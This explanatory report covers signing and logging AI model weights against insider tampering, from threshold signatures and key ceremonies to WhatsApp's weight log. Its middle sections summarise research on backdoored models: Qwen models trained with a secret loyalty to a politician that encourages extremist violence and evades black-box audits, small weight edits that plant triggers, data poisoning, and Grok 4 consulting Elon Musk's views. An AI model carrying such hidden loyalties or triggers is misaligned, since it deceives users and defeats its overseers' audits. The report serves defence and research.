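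Such tokens should come only from Microsoft's identity system, but the intruders signed these elsewhere, so any checks and approvals Microsoft had built into that system made no difference. The key should have worked only for consumer accounts, but a separate flaw widened the damage by letting corporate mail servers accept it too.

Microsoft learned of the intrusion from the US State Department, which noticed unusual access to its mail systems on 15 June. The next day, the department saw several alerts from a rule it had written for a log that Microsoft sold as a premium service, and it contacted the company. On 26 June, Microsoft found that the intruders had signed their tokens with the 2016 key. It drew up 46 hypotheses about what had happened, including that an insider had stolen the key during its creation. Nine months later, Microsoft still didn't know how or when the intruders had obtained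 it.

A model vendor with a single signing key runs the same risk. Suppose its HSM requires three of five operators to approve a signature, but the engineer who created the key kept a copy from before it went into the device. She can sign altered weights at home without the other operators, and the agency's verifier will accept them. A multi-signature or a threshold signature removes this weakness if no single person ever held enough keys or shares to sign, because a copy of one key or share can't produce a valid signature alone.

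The comparison is imperfect because Microsoft's identity system issues tokens automatically, at a volume no group of human approvers could handle, whereas vendors release models rarely enough for people to take part in every signature.

### Secret sharing in small numbers

Threshold signatures are based on secret sharing, a method Adi Shamir published in 1979. It uses the fact that two points determine a straight line, while one point doesn't determine the line's slope or height.

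Take a secret key of 7 and a rule that any two shareholders can use it. Somebody picks a random slope, say 3, and gets the line

f(x) = 7 + 3x (modulo 17)

"Modulo 17" means that after each calculation one keeps only the remainder on division by 17, so 19 becomes 2. The secret is the value of the line at x = 0. Three shareholders receive the values at x = 1, 2 and 3:

- f(1) = 10
- f(2) = 13
- f(3) = 16

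Shareholders 1 and 3 can recover the secret by multiplying each share by a weight and adding the results modulo 17. The weights depend only on which shareholders take part. When the shareholders at positions i and j work together, the weight for i's share is j / (j − i). Dividing by a number modulo 17 means multiplying by its inverse, the number whose product with it leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 17. Since 2 × 9 = 18, which leaves a remainder of 1, dividing by 2 is the same as multiplying by 9.

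- Shareholder 1's weight is 3 / (3 − 1) = 3 × 9 = 27, which leaves 10.
- Shareholder 3's weight is 1 / (1 − 3) = −9, which leaves 8.

The weighted sum is 10 × 10 + 8 × 16 = 228. Since 13 × 17 = 221, the remainder is 7, which is the secret.

One share reveals nothing about the secret. Shareholder 1 knows that the line passes through 10 at x = 1, but every possible secret from 0 to 16 has exactly one slope that gives this value, so all 17 remain equally likely. A 3-of-5 rule works the same way with a curve, f(x) = s + ax + bx², which takes three points to determine. In general, a k-of-n rule needs a polynomial of degree k − 1. Real systems replace 17 with a prime number of about 76 digits.

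With plain secret sharing, two shareholders would have to bring their shares together on one computer to sign, and anyone who controlled that computer would then have the whole key. A threshold signature avoids this by applying the weights to pieces of the signature instead of to the shares.

### How FROST makes one signature from several shares

The best-documented method is FROST. *The Flexible Round-Optimized Schnorr Threshold (FROST) Protocol for Two-Round Schnorr Signatures* (Connolly, Komlo and colleagues, 2024) specifies it in full. FROST builds on Schnorr signatures, and many programs already verify Ed25519, a common variant of them.

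An ordinary Schnorr signature uses a public starting point G in a mathematical group. Anyone can multiply G by a number, but nobody knows a practical way to work backwards from the result to the number. The signing key is a number s, and the public key is PK = s·G. To sign a message m, such as a model's manifest, the signer:

1. picks a fresh random number r, called a nonce, and computes R = r·G;
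2. computes a challenge c, which is a digest of R, PK and m read as a number;
3. computes z = r + c·s.

The signature is the pair (R, z). The verifier recomputes c and checks that

z·G = R + c·PK

Both sides equal (r + c·s)·G if the signer knew s. The nonce r hides the key s, since anyone who knew r could solve for s.

FROST divides both r and s among the signers. A coordinator passes messages between them and adds up the results, but holds no secrets.

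1. **Key generation.** Each shareholder i receives a share sᵢ = f(i) of the key s. Everyone learns the public key PK and the public value sᵢ·G for each share.
2. **Nonce commitments.** Each participating signer picks two random nonces, dᵢ and eᵢ, keeps them secret, and sends the coordinator Dᵢ = dᵢ·G and Eᵢ = eᵢ·G. These values commit the signer to the nonces without revealing them.
3. **Binding factors.** The coordinator sends every signer the message and the full list of commitments. From these and the public key, each signer computes a number ρᵢ for every participant, using a digest function.
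4. **Shared nonce and challenge.** Each signer adds up Dᵢ + ρᵢ·Eᵢ over all participants to get R, then computes the challenge c from R, PK and m, exactly as a single signer would.
5. **Partial signatures.** Each signer computes zᵢ = dᵢ + ρᵢ·eᵢ + λᵢ·sᵢ·c, where λᵢ is the signer's weight from secret sharing, and sends zᵢ to the coordinator.
6. **Sum.** The coordinator adds the partial signatures to get z and publishes (R, z).

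The small numbers from before show why this works. Signers 1 and 3 hold the shares 10 and 16, with weights 10 and 8. Suppose signer 1 picks the nonces 4 and 2 and has a binding factor of 3, signer 3 picks 5 and 3 and has a binding factor of 2, and the challenge comes out as 6. Then, modulo 17:

- z₁ = 4 + 3 × 2 + 10 × 10 × 6 = 610, which leaves 15
- z₃ = 5 + 2 × 3 + 8 × 16 × 6 = 779, which leaves 14
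- z = 15 + 14 = 29, which leaves 12

The nonces add up to 4 + 6 + 5 + 6 = 21, which is 4 modulo 17, so R = 4·G. The verifier has PK only as a point and does not learn that it equals 7·G. It compares 12·G with R + 6·PK, which is (4 + 42)·G = 46·G. Since 46 is 12 modulo 17, the check passes, although neither signer learned the key or the other's share.

The binding factors address a weakness in earlier threshold versions of Schnorr. An attacker who ran many signing sessions at once could combine pieces from them into a signature on a message the honest signers had never seen. Because ρᵢ depends on the message and on everybody's commitments, a partial signature made for one session is useless in another. Signers also have to delete their nonces after a single use. Connolly and colleagues warn that reusing a nonce lets an attacker recover the entire key.

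FROST remains secure even if the coordinator and up to k − 1 of the signers are dishonest. Under a 3-of-5 rule, an insider group that runs the coordinator and holds two shares still can't produce a signature. The group can ask an honest third signer to take part, though, and the mathematics doesn't help that person decide whether to sign. Connolly and colleagues recommend that signers validate each message so that they do not become "signing oracles for arbitrary messages", but this is hard to do when looking at a list of digests.

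### Who creates the shares

The security of every later signature depends on how the shares are created. In the simplest method, a dealer generates the key, computes the shares and sends one to each holder. Participants have to trust the dealer to use good randomness, keep the key confidential and delete it afterwards. Connolly and colleagues describe a check, called verifiable secret sharing, that lets shareholders confirm that their shares lie on the same polynomial, but it can't show that the dealer deleted the key. If the dealer is one of the insiders, they could keep a copy, which would put the vendor back in Microsoft's position.

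In joint key generation, which Connolly and colleagues mention as the alternative but do not specify, nobody ever has the whole key. Each participant invents a random line and sends every other participant one point on it. In the small example, the three lines could be:

- 2 + x, from participant 1
- 4 + 5x, from participant 2
- 1 + 14x, from participant 3

Participant 1 adds the values of the three lines at x = 1, which are 3, 9 and 15, and gets 27. Dividing 27 by 17 leaves 10, which is the share participant 1 held before. The share is the same because the three lines sum to 7 + 20x, which reduces to 7 + 3x since 20 leaves 3 when divided by 17. The key is 2 + 4 + 1 = 7, but each participant knows only one of those three numbers. Anyone trying to learn the key would still need enough shares to meet the quorum.

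A vendor that already signs with a single key can't get this protection by splitting that key, because any copy made before the split would still produce valid signatures. The vendor has to have its signers jointly generate a new key and persuade customers to set their verifiers to reject the old one.

### NIST and the move to post-quantum signatures

FROST is usable today but is not an official standard. The document by Connolly and colleagues has informational status and records the consensus of a cryptography research group. The US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), whose choices many governments and vendors follow, published notes on threshold versions of Schnorr and the related EdDSA signatures in August 2022. NIST still lists those notes as a draft.

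NIST took a larger step in January 2026 with a public call for threshold schemes, *NIST First Call for Multi-Party Threshold Schemes* (Brandão and Peralta, 2026). The call covers encryption and other tools as well as signatures. Teams first submit a short preview and give a talk, and later must deliver a full package with a specification, open-source code, test results and notes on patents. NIST received 26 previews in the first round, 10 in the second and 24 in the third, and scheduled the third-round talks for September and October 2026. The previews include one for FROST from a team of twelve. NIST planned to confirm the deadlines for full packages only after the third round. Public analysis and a report on the submissions will follow, and the report may recommend further steps. A NIST standard that a model vendor could cite in a contract is therefore probably years away.

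Vendors that want signatures to last also have to consider quantum computers. A sufficiently powerful one could compute a Schnorr signing key from the public key, and Connolly and colleagues say that FROST doesn't aim to resist this. NIST's main replacement, ML-DSA, is a signature scheme based on different mathematics, and it is harder to split. An ML-DSA signer computes a candidate signature, checks whether it could leak information about the key, and starts again if it could. *TALUS* (2026), which proposes a threshold version, explains that this check depends on the secret key, so shareholders have to perform it on shares. In earlier compatible schemes, this required several extra rounds of communication. TALUS chooses suitable nonces in advance so that the signers can skip the slow part of the check when they sign.

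Earlier methods are also limited in scale or format. According to *FIPS 204-Compatible Threshold ML-DSA via Shamir Nonce DKG* (2026), one family produces standard signatures but in practice works only for thresholds of up to six. Another handles any threshold by adding large amounts of statistical noise, which increases the signature to about 17 kilobytes, roughly five times the normal size, and breaks the standard format. At least three teams have submitted threshold ML-DSA schemes to NIST, under the names Mithril, Quorus and TALUS. The Mithril and TALUS teams indicated that patents may apply, which could deter open-source projects.

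Few of these limits matter for model releases. A vendor that wants three of five approvers stays below six, and taking several rounds to sign a terabyte of weights is acceptable. A vendor that doesn't want to wait for a threshold scheme can use a multi-signature made of ordinary ML-DSA signatures. *Domain Specific Post Quantum Signatures for Blockchains* (2026) lists checking each signer's signature separately as one option for a committee, and says a signature at ML-DSA's middle security level is 3,309 bytes. Three signatures therefore take less than 10 kilobytes, which is trivial beside the fifty weight files, though it can be a burden on a blockchain, where every participant stores every signature.

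### Key ceremonies at the DNS root and at Sigstore

The best-known quorum in everyday use protects the domain name system (DNS), which translates names such as nist.gov into network addresses. Software can check the answers through a chain of signatures that starts with the root key. Public Technical Identifiers manages this key under a contract from ICANN, the body that coordinates internet names. Staff and outside keyholders use it at planned sessions, called key ceremonies, in one of two secure facilities.

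An HSM quorum protects the DNS root key, with secret sharing for the backups. Public Technical Identifiers' *Root Zone KSK Operator Key Management Policy* (2025) requires three of seven "crypto officers" to activate any device that holds the key. The officers must come from separate organisations with no affiliation to Public Technical Identifiers, ICANN or Verisign, the company whose keys the root key signs. They insert their credentials one at a time, and enough of them must stay in the room while the device is active. The policy publishes the PIN for every smartcard, 11223344, so the design evidently relies on physical control of the cards rather than on keeping the PIN secret.

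Backups need a stricter rule, since somebody with a backup and the means to decrypt it could rebuild the key outside the facility. The operator encrypts each backup with a second key and divides that key into seven shares, any five of which can restore it. The shareholders also come from outside organisations, and no person or organisation may hold the complete encryption key. If the operator loses track of a backup in transit before a new root key enters service, it must treat that root key as compromised and never use it.

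The policy also limits what a quorum can do. Officers may activate the root key only to prove possession of it or to sign the short list of keys used in the root zone. A signature may be valid for at most 21 days. Anyone present at a ceremony can compare the list's digest with the expected one. A model-signing quorum could copy most of these rules, but it would be approving a terabyte of weights instead of a short list.

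Sigstore protects its own root differently, with a multi-signature under The Update Framework. Sigstore says the root's five keyholders come from different companies and academic institutions and established the root at a public signing ceremony. The root file from that 2021 ceremony required signatures from three of the five. Verifiers use the file to identify the keys of Fulcio, the certificate authority, and Rekor, the log.

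These five people do not approve models. Their quorum protects a vendor that signs through Sigstore only by making it hard for an attacker to substitute a false Fulcio or Rekor. A single engineer may still control the vendor's release account, and if she signed altered weights, her signature would trace back to a root that three independent keyholders had signed.

### Delay, lost shares and emergencies

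Critics of quorums point out that they slow work down. Banerjee and Aarne accept that many of their security measures impose "significant productivity taxes" and that this discourages companies from adopting them. Public Technical Identifiers plans for delays. It must be able to hold a ceremony at 30 days' notice, and if it expects a long interruption, its managers can approve extra signatures in advance, which it stores securely and releases as they fall due.

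A model vendor can't sign weights before it has trained them, but it also has less need to sign ahead, because a large model takes months to prepare and collecting three approvals might add a day. Speed matters more when a vendor has to withdraw a faulty model, and the vendor could let one person do that while still requiring three for a release. A malicious withdrawal would interrupt service, but it wouldn't get altered weights accepted.

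Lost shares are a more serious problem for threshold signatures than for HSM quorums. Under a 3-of-5 rule, a vendor can lose two shares and still sign. If it loses a third, the key is gone, and every customer has to install a new public key. The DNS operator makes each backup shareholder prove every year that the share still exists. It can also replace lost shares, because the HSMs hold the whole root key. A vendor with a pure threshold key has no whole copy, so the remaining holders would need to create a new set of shares while at least three remain.

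Absent or obstructive signers can also disrupt signing. One bad partial signature spoils a FROST session, but the coordinator can test each partial signature, identify who sent the bad one, and start again with someone else. Connolly and colleagues also mention ROAST, an add-on that keeps signing going despite misbehaving participants. Under a 3-of-5 rule, it takes three people to block signing permanently.

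Insiders could most easily get around the rule through emergency access. Public Technical Identifiers' *Root Zone KSK Operator Disaster Recovery and Business Contingency Procedure* (2025) covers what happens when the crypto officers can't attend the ceremony. Staff first try to postpone it or, if time permits, have the officers send in the physical keys to their safe deposit boxes. If neither is possible before the current signatures expire, staff drill the boxes open, film themselves doing it and write signed statements about it. If staff can't reach the secure facilities either, they generate a temporary root key in another HSM and publish it for software worldwide to adopt.

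With the boxes open and the PIN in print, the operator's staff can activate the key without any of the seven officers. The quorum of outsiders therefore prevents misuse only in normal times. In an emergency, the film and the statements replace it, and they detect misuse rather than prevent it. That may be a sensible trade for the DNS, which would start to fail within weeks if nobody could sign. A model that ships a week late does far less harm. If a vendor keeps an emergency signing key that one executive can use, and customers' verifiers accept it like any other key, the vendor in effect has a 1-of-1 rule.

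## The objection that signers cannot recognise altered weights

Sceptics accept that logs and quorums work as designed, but object that both handle only digests, which don't show how a model behaves. If an engineer gives the model a secret loyalty by altering its weights before the vendor's approval process begins (route 4), honest signers approve the release, the log records it, and the agency's verifier accepts the model.

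Promoters of model signing acknowledge this limit. When Google announced the first stable version of the OpenSSF signing tool in 2025, it claimed that checking signatures at every step guarantees that users can trust a model, assuming "the training infrastructure is trustworthy and not compromised". An insider group with access to training breaks that condition.

Having the model tested before they sign helps signers only if tests can find a disposition that somebody has deliberately hidden.

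### Models loyal to one politician

Lamerton and Roger (2026) tested this in *Narrow Secret Loyalty Dodges Black-Box Audits*. They trained three of Alibaba's Qwen-2.5 models, with 1.5, 7 and 32 billion parameters, to be secretly loyal to a particular politician. If a user held extreme views and wanted to act on them in a way that would benefit the politician, the model encouraged violence or sabotage. In every other conversation it was meant to behave like the original model.

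The training data consisted of 60,237 synthetic conversations. Many were counterexamples, in which the user either wanted to help the politician but wasn't an extremist, or was an extremist who supported somebody else. The model learned to refuse in both cases, which kept the loyalty narrow and made it harder to discover by accident. In new conversations where an extremist wanted to help the politician, the loyalty appeared about 70% of the time at all three model sizes. It appeared in at most 2.5% of conversations without the extremist element and at most 1% of those about other politicians. A 7-billion-parameter model trained without counterexamples encouraged extremists who supported other politicians in 19% of cases.

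Lamerton and Roger then audited the models by talking to them, without looking at the weights (a black-box audit). They used five fixed techniques:

- asking the model directly whom it serves;
- writing the beginning of its answer for it;
- writing the beginning of a "hidden" planning note for it to continue;
- prompting it without the usual chat format;
- letting it write both sides of a conversation.

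Each technique produced 30 responses per model at each of five levels of prior knowledge. The table gives the number of responses, out of 150, that revealed the loyalty.

| What the auditor knew | 1.5 billion | 7 billion | 32 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| **1.** Models can have hidden objectives | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **2.** Models can have secret loyalties | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| **3.** Level 2, plus what activates this loyalty | 0 | 0 | 0 |
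| **4.** Level 2, plus the politician's name | 7 | 5 | 9 |
| **5.** Both the name and what activates the loyalty | 7 | 20 | 25 |

At the first three levels, none of the 1,350 responses revealed anything. Lamerton and Roger also ran Petri, an automated auditing agent that invents scenarios and holds conversations with a model. Its scores for the trained models stayed close to those for untrained ones until Petri was given both the name and the activating condition. Even then, a hand count found the loyal behaviour in 40% to 50% of Petri's conversations with the three trained models, but loyal-looking answers in 70% of those with the untrained 1.5-billion-parameter model. A small model will often help an extremist without any special training, so one such answer is weak evidence that a model was trained to be loyal.

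These detection rates can understate or overstate how well a real auditor would do. An auditor doesn't need a high rate, because one convincing confession is enough to stop a release, and at level 4 the fixed techniques produced between five and nine per model while the untrained models produced none. The scoring was also strict, counting a confession only if it included the politician, the activating condition and the behaviour. But Lamerton and Roger knew which loyalty they had trained, so of the 106 responses their automated judge flagged across all the models, they could discard the 35 that didn't match it. A real auditor wouldn't know the loyalty and couldn't rule out false confessions this way.

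An attacker can also make the loyalty harder to find by diluting the training data. When poisoned conversations made up 3% to 12.5% of the data, the loyalty still appeared in 55% to 65% of the conversations where it was meant to. At level 4, however, the fixed techniques found one revealing response in 150 for two of the models and none for the third.

The models are small by current standards and the loyalty is crude, so the numbers don't apply directly to a frontier release. A vendor could run far more audits than Lamerton and Roger did, but Lamerton and Roger think a well-resourced attacker could build a more reliable loyalty than theirs.

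### Starting from a list of suspects

Knowing the politician's name raised the number of detections from none to a few. *AIs with Secret Loyalties are a Serious but Addressable Threat* calls the threat addressable for a related reason. A secret loyalty has to favour somebody in particular, which gives defenders a starting point they lack when a model develops bad behaviour by accident. The paper considers simple secret loyalties feasible already, since researchers have trained them into open-weight models and black-box audits have missed them. It also mentions a deployed frontier model that systematically consulted one person's views before answering some politically sensitive questions. The description fits xAI's Grok 4, which users caught looking up Elon Musk's opinions in July 2025. xAI called the behaviour unintended. The paper suggests that governance, market pressure and public scrutiny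 can deal with published loyalties, but that loyalties designed to escape those pressures need technical defences, and it proposes five lines of research.

For an insider group, the list of suspects is fairly short and might contain the vendor's executives, its largest shareholders and a few governments. With 50 names and 150 responses for each, a level 4 audit would take 7,500 responses, which a company about to release a frontier model could easily afford.

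Lamerton and Roger are less hopeful about searching this way, because an auditor verifying a loyalty must vary the activating condition as well as the name. Testing 50 names against 100 conditions, with 20 Petri conversations for each pair, would take 100,000 conversations. They call brute-force search over even a moderately broad set of possibilities prohibitive. A large vendor could perhaps afford 100,000 conversations for an important release, but nobody can list every condition an attacker might choose. The results would also be noisy. When Lamerton and Roger gave the fixed techniques the correct condition but the wrong politician, between 4% and 8% of the 7-billion-parameter model's responses still looked like hits, compared with 18% when the politician was also correct.

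Broader loyalties can defeat many methods for finding backdoors (hidden behaviours that a particular input sets off), because those methods try to reconstruct the input. *How Secret Loyalty Differs from Standard Backdoor Threats* points out that a model that uses its own judgement about when to help its principal needs no external trigger, so there is nothing to reconstruct. Banerjee and Aarne think that current models lack the awareness and agency for this but may acquire both in the near future. Auditors would have more occasions to notice a broad loyalty, but the model would have to be clever enough to judge when to act, and so might recognise an audit.

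### Looking inside the weights

The vendor's own auditors have the weights and the training records, so they can do more than talk to the model. Banerjee and Aarne consider black-box testing inadequate for finding backdoors or secret loyalties, and say that examining a model's internal workings can often reveal backdoors that conversation misses. Lamerton and Roger agree that examining the internal workings looks more promising. They cite an Anthropic experiment in which probes, which are simple classifiers that read a model's internal activity, detected planted backdoors, but they add that nobody yet knows whether probes would work on a model trained to defeat them.

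An alteration can be very small. In *Weight-Space Backdoors in Open-Weight LLMs*, Tanveer (2026) planted a backdoor in Microsoft's Phi-2 in 332 seconds by changing about 5,600 of its 2.8 billion parameters (0.0002%). The altered model produced a chosen word whenever its input contained the trigger, but on eight ordinary prompts its top prediction for the next word was unchanged at every position tested. Eight prompts are a small sample, but the result casts some doubt on Banerjee and Aarne's expectation, based on cruder kinds of tampering, that direct changes to the weights would be detectable from a higher error rate.

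Tanveer also built a scanner and tried it on 22 models, five of which had backdoors. It labelled four of the five as backdoored and marked the fifth as suspicious, along with all 17 clean models. Signers could reasonably refuse a model that such a scanner labels as backdoored, but they could not use it to clear one. Tanveer developed the scanner using the same 22 models, so it may do worse on unfamiliar ones.

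Mathematical results also give reason to doubt that inspection can always work. *Planting Undetectable Backdoors in Machine Learning Models* (Goldwasser, Kim and colleagues, 2022) proved that a dishonest trainer can add a backdoor to any classifier so that someone who can only query it cannot feasibly find any input on which it differs from the honest version. The proof assumes that secure digital signatures exist, as does model signing. In effect, the classifier checks its input for a hidden valid signature, which only the attacker has the key to make. An inspector who can read the weights might spot this signature check. The paper proves that a backdoor can be hidden from such an inspector only for some simple networks built on random features, and only if certain mathematical problems are as hard as cryptographers believe. *Injecting Undetectable Backdoors in Obfuscated Neural Networks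 and Language Models* (Kalavasis and colleagues, 2024) extended the idea to deep networks whose code the attacker has scrambled, under stronger assumptions. However, *Oblivious Defense in ML Models* (Goldwasser, Shafer and colleagues, 2024) showed that, for certain simple kinds of function, a defender can remove a backdoor without first detecting it. Together, these results rule out a general guarantee that inspection will find every backdoor, but they don't prove that an inspector would miss a secret loyalty in an ordinary language model.

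### The Bybit theft

The Bybit theft shows that signers can fail to understand what they are signing, even though that is easier than judging a model. On 21 February 2025, thieves took about $1.5 billion in ether, a cryptocurrency, from Bybit, a large exchange. The FBI attributed the theft to North Korea. Bybit kept the ether in a wallet that released funds only after several people signed, each with a separate key on a hardware device.

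The thieves didn't need to steal those keys. According to Sygnia and Verichains, the security firms that investigated for Bybit, the thieves broke into the systems of Safe, which supplied the wallet's web interface, and changed the code of the page that Bybit's staff used. When the signers opened the page to approve a routine transfer between Bybit's own wallets, it displayed that transfer but sent their hardware devices a different transaction, which replaced the program controlling the wallet with one the thieves had written. The devices showed this transaction in a form that people can't easily read, and the signers approved it anyway, a practice called blind signing. Once enough of them had signed, the thieves emptied the wallet.

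Bybit's quorum gave no more protection than a single signer would have, because all its members relied on the same web page. A model vendor would have the same weakness if its release system computed the digest, displayed it beside the words "evaluated checkpoint" and passed it to the signers' devices. Anyone able to change that system's code could get honest signers to sign altered weights. Bybit's attackers had to break in from outside, but an insider group might already include the person who maintains the release page. The fraudulent transaction went straight onto a public blockchain, but that record only helped investigators trace the money after it had been stolen.

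A cryptocurrency transaction is short and its effect follows from its code, so an expert who decoded the Bybit transaction on another computer could have seen that it replaced the wallet's program. Nobody can decode a terabyte of model weights like that. But model signers have more time than the Bybit signers had, and they can get a trustworthy digest from the people who tested the model and compare it with the digest of the weights they are about to sign.

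### Comparing digests on separate machines

Signers who can't judge how a model behaves can still check that it is the model the vendor evaluated. Suppose the vendor of the agency's model requires three of five signers and follows these steps:

1. The evaluation team finishes its tests. On the machine that ran them, it computes the digests of the 52 files that the machine loaded, builds the manifest and computes the manifest's own digest. It puts this last digest in its report and sends the report directly to all five signers.
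2. The release team copies the files to the release storage and requests signatures.
3. Each signer copies the files to a separate machine that the release team doesn't administer, recomputes all 52 digests and rebuilds the manifest.
4. Each signer compares the digest of the rebuilt manifest with the one in the report.
5. If the two match, the signer checks that the signing device displays the same digest, and signs.

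At one gigabyte per second, reading and hashing a terabyte takes about 17 minutes, so the check costs very little.

Suppose an engineer in the insider group wants to add a secret loyalty by changing weights in the seventeenth file. The engineer can make the change before or after the evaluation. The table shows the first four characters of each manifest's digest, with invented values.

| What happened | Digest in the report | Digest the signers compute | Outcome |
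|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody altered the weights | 7c1e | 7c1e | They sign the genuine model |
| The engineer altered them after the evaluation | 7c1e | e05d | They refuse |
| The engineer altered them before the evaluation | e05d | e05d | They sign the altered model |

The signers receive the same files in the second and third rows. Only the report differs, because in the third case the evaluators tested the altered model and didn't notice anything wrong.

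The check is very strong against a swap after evaluation. An edit to 5,600 weights changes the digest as completely as replacing the whole model would, so the signers can detect it without a scanner or any theory of what the attacker wanted. If they refuse to sign, the agency never receives a validly signed copy. A quorum whose members make this check before approving can therefore prevent the attack.

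It also depends on the signers' machines being independent of each other and of the release team, which a vendor could easily get wrong. An administrator who manages all five machines can make each one display a false match, as the Bybit page did. A group that already includes two of the five signers needs to deceive only one more, so compromising any one honest signer's machine could be enough.

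The digest in the report needs the same care. Evaluators often test a model by sending it questions over an internal network. A group that controls the server could run the clean model during the tests and give the evaluators the digests of the altered files. The report would then match the release, and the signers would approve weights that nobody had tested. The evaluators in the example therefore compute the digests from the files that the test machine loaded. At least two evaluators should do this separately, since one dishonest evaluator could otherwise write a false digest into the report.

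Digests can also change for harmless reasons, such as when the vendor quantizes the weights after testing or splits them into files differently. Signers who often see harmless mismatches will soon start approving them without investigating. The vendor can avoid this by evaluating the exact files it intends to release. Otherwise, each signer has to repeat the conversion and check that it gives the same result. Liu and Tsai's reproductions of quantized files suggest that this is practical when the vendor records all its settings.

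### Changes made before the evaluation

A vendor can make the same comparison earlier in development, using the signed checkpoints that Banerjee and Aarne favour. Google recommends verifying a model before every use, including when one training run starts from the result of another. This check would expose a checkpoint that somebody had replaced in storage between two stages.

Comparing digests doesn't work within a training stage. Training changes the weights at every step, so, as Banerjee and Aarne point out, there is no stable digest to compare with. The checkpoint at the end of a fine-tuning run should differ from the one at the start, and a signer can't tell from the digests whether an extra day of unauthorised training is part of the difference. Saving the complete weights at every step would help, but a one-terabyte model trained for 100,000 steps would need 100,000 terabytes of storage.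 Banerjee and Aarne expect storage to be a major obstacle.

A more thorough check would be to repeat the training. If a run always gave exactly the same result from the same starting weights, data and settings, a second team could rerun it on its own machines and compare the final digest. A mismatch would expose an engineer who had slipped in extra training. But training isn't normally repeatable to the last bit, and Banerjee and Aarne list deterministic training as a subject for research. Repeating a frontier model's initial training would also be enormously expensive. Repeating a short fine-tuning run is more realistic, and an insider would find it easiest to add a precise loyalty in the later stages of training.

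Even an exact repetition of the training would miss poisoned data, because the second team would train on the same conversations, get the same altered weights and report a match. Someone therefore has to examine the data. Lamerton and Roger got better results from doing this than from questioning the models. They had Claude Haiku 4.5, a commercial language model, rate 100 randomly chosen training conversations for how concerning they were. When 12.5% of the data was poisoned, five of the seven conversations with the highest rating were poisoned, compared with one of three when about 3% of the data was poisoned. A single blatant example would be reason enough for signers to delay a release.

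But their poisoned conversations openly encouraged violence on a politician's behalf, so they were easy to recognise. Banerjee and Aarne cite a newer technique, Phantom Transfer, that hides the poison in innocent-looking text. A language model told exactly how the attack worked and what behaviour it produced still failed to filter out the poisoned examples. An insider who got such data into an approved training set could get signatures from honest signers even if they had recomputed every digest and repeated the whole training run.

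## Do verifiers refuse weights that are not in the log?

A signer can produce a valid signature without publishing anything, so a group that misuses the vendor's signature can stay out of the log unless the customer's verifier refuses weights that are not in it. Advocates of logs assume that the group will leave a public entry, and this is the first point on which they and critics disagree.

If the agency's verifier accepts any valid signature, two engineers who have signed altered weights can leave them out of the log, as with the forty-first release described earlier. If it also requires an inclusion proof, the engineers can't reuse the proof from an earlier release, because it covers a different digest, and they can't make a new one without the log operator's key. They can still get the altered weights accepted, but only by submitting the digest for the operator to publish, so they can't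 do it in secret.

The rule also has to apply to every kind of signature the verifier accepts. If the agency accepts both Sigstore signatures and signatures made with a corporate certificate, the engineers will use the certificate, which needs no log entry. When a vendor switches from one method to the other, as IBM has done, customers who run both old and new models are exposed to the same bypass unless they accept each method only for particular releases.

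### How browsers made logging compulsory

On the web, the pressure to log certificates came from browser makers. Google's Chrome first required logging in 2015, for extended validation certificates, an expensive type for which the certificate authority checks a company's legal identity. At first, a site with an unlogged certificate of this type only lost the green company name in the address bar.

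That September, Google found a logged certificate for google.com that it had never requested. Employees of Symantec, then one of the largest certificate authorities, had issued it. The company said they did so during internal testing. Symantec dismissed them and reported 23 unauthorised test certificates. Google searched the logs and found more within minutes. Symantec then counted another 164 for 76 domains, plus 2,458 for domains nobody had registered. Chrome then required Symantec to log every certificate it issued from June 2016.

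This is the web's closest precedent for the insider problem, because people with legitimate access made the certificates. But they weren't trying to hide, so the case is better evidence about careless insiders than about a determined group.

Chrome extended the requirement to all authorities for certificates issued after April 2018. Safari followed later that year and Firefox in 2025. Chrome now shows a full-page warning unless a certificate comes with signed timestamps from logs run by at least two different operators. An authority can still issue a certificate in secret, but most people's browsers will reject it.

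A few browser makers write the software that checks certificates for nearly everyone, so a handful of their decisions changed the whole web. AI models have no equivalent group of companies, and customers load them with many different programs. Most of these programs don't check signatures by default, let alone log proofs.

### WhatsApp's log of language-model weights

Meta has deployed a system that is meant to refuse unlogged weights, though it built the system to keep WhatsApp messages private. WhatsApp encrypts messages so that only the people in a conversation can read them, but some of its AI features, such as summaries of unread messages, need a model too large for a phone. *Private Processing for WhatsApp* (2025), a Meta white paper last updated on 20 October 2026, explains how the company runs such models on its servers without gaining access to the messages. Each model runs in a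 confidential virtual machine, a sealed-off computer inside a server. The processor encrypts the machine's memory to keep out even the server's administrators.

Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, keeps an append-only log of what goes into these machines. Meta describes twelve namespaces, which are separate lists for different kinds of content. The language model has its own namespace, prod.pc.predictor.llm, and so do the system prompts, which are standing instructions that a model receives before the user's text. Logging the prompts is useful because an insider can change how a model behaves by rewriting its instructions without changing the weights, and a signature in the OpenSSF format normally covers only the model's files.

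A new language model reaches users in the following steps.

1. Meta archives the weights and sends their digest to Cloudflare.
2. Cloudflare adds the digest to the log with the time and a running number, called an epoch, and returns its signature.
3. The server passes the weights and Cloudflare's signature to the confidential virtual machine.
4. Software inside the machine recomputes the digest and loads the weights only if the result matches what Cloudflare signed.
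5. The machine includes Cloudflare's signature in its attestation, a statement in which the processor vouches for the software and data that the machine has loaded.
6. Whoever connects to the machine checks the attestation before sending it any messages.

Meta's white paper does not describe a separate vendor signature on the weights. The machines refuse anything that is not in the log, so permission to submit a digest to Cloudflare serves the same purpose as a signing key, and Meta would have to guard it the same way.

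### Who checks whom

Hess, Hussain and colleagues (2025) audited WhatsApp's Private Processing system for the security firm Trail of Bits before the system launched. Their report, *Meta WhatsApp Private Processing Security Assessment with Fix Review*, describes a chain of checks. The user's phone checks the orchestrator, the machine that receives each request. The orchestrator checks the predictor, the machine that runs the language model, and the predictor checks the weights. The phone itself never receives the weights or computes their digest. If its check of the orchestrator fails, the phone closes the connection without sending any messages.

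The phone can rely on the later checks because the software that performs them is in the log too. If an insider changed the orchestrator to accept a predictor with unlogged weights, the orchestrator's digest would change, and the phone would refuse to connect unless Cloudflare had logged the new digest. Meta releases this software to eligible researchers, who could look for such a change.

Cloudflare's public key is built into the WhatsApp app, so an insider who controls Meta's servers can't set up a substitute log and get phones to accept it. To change the key, the insider would have to get a new version of the app onto the phone. The app also sends its list of trusted log keys with each request, and the orchestrator checks that the list includes every log key the orchestrator uses.

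### Expiry and revocation

Log entries are permanent, so without a further rule an insider could bring back an old release after its flaws became known. Meta limits how long each kind of content stays valid, counting from the time in Cloudflare's signature. The limit is weeks for the base software and months for language models, which Meta updates less regularly.

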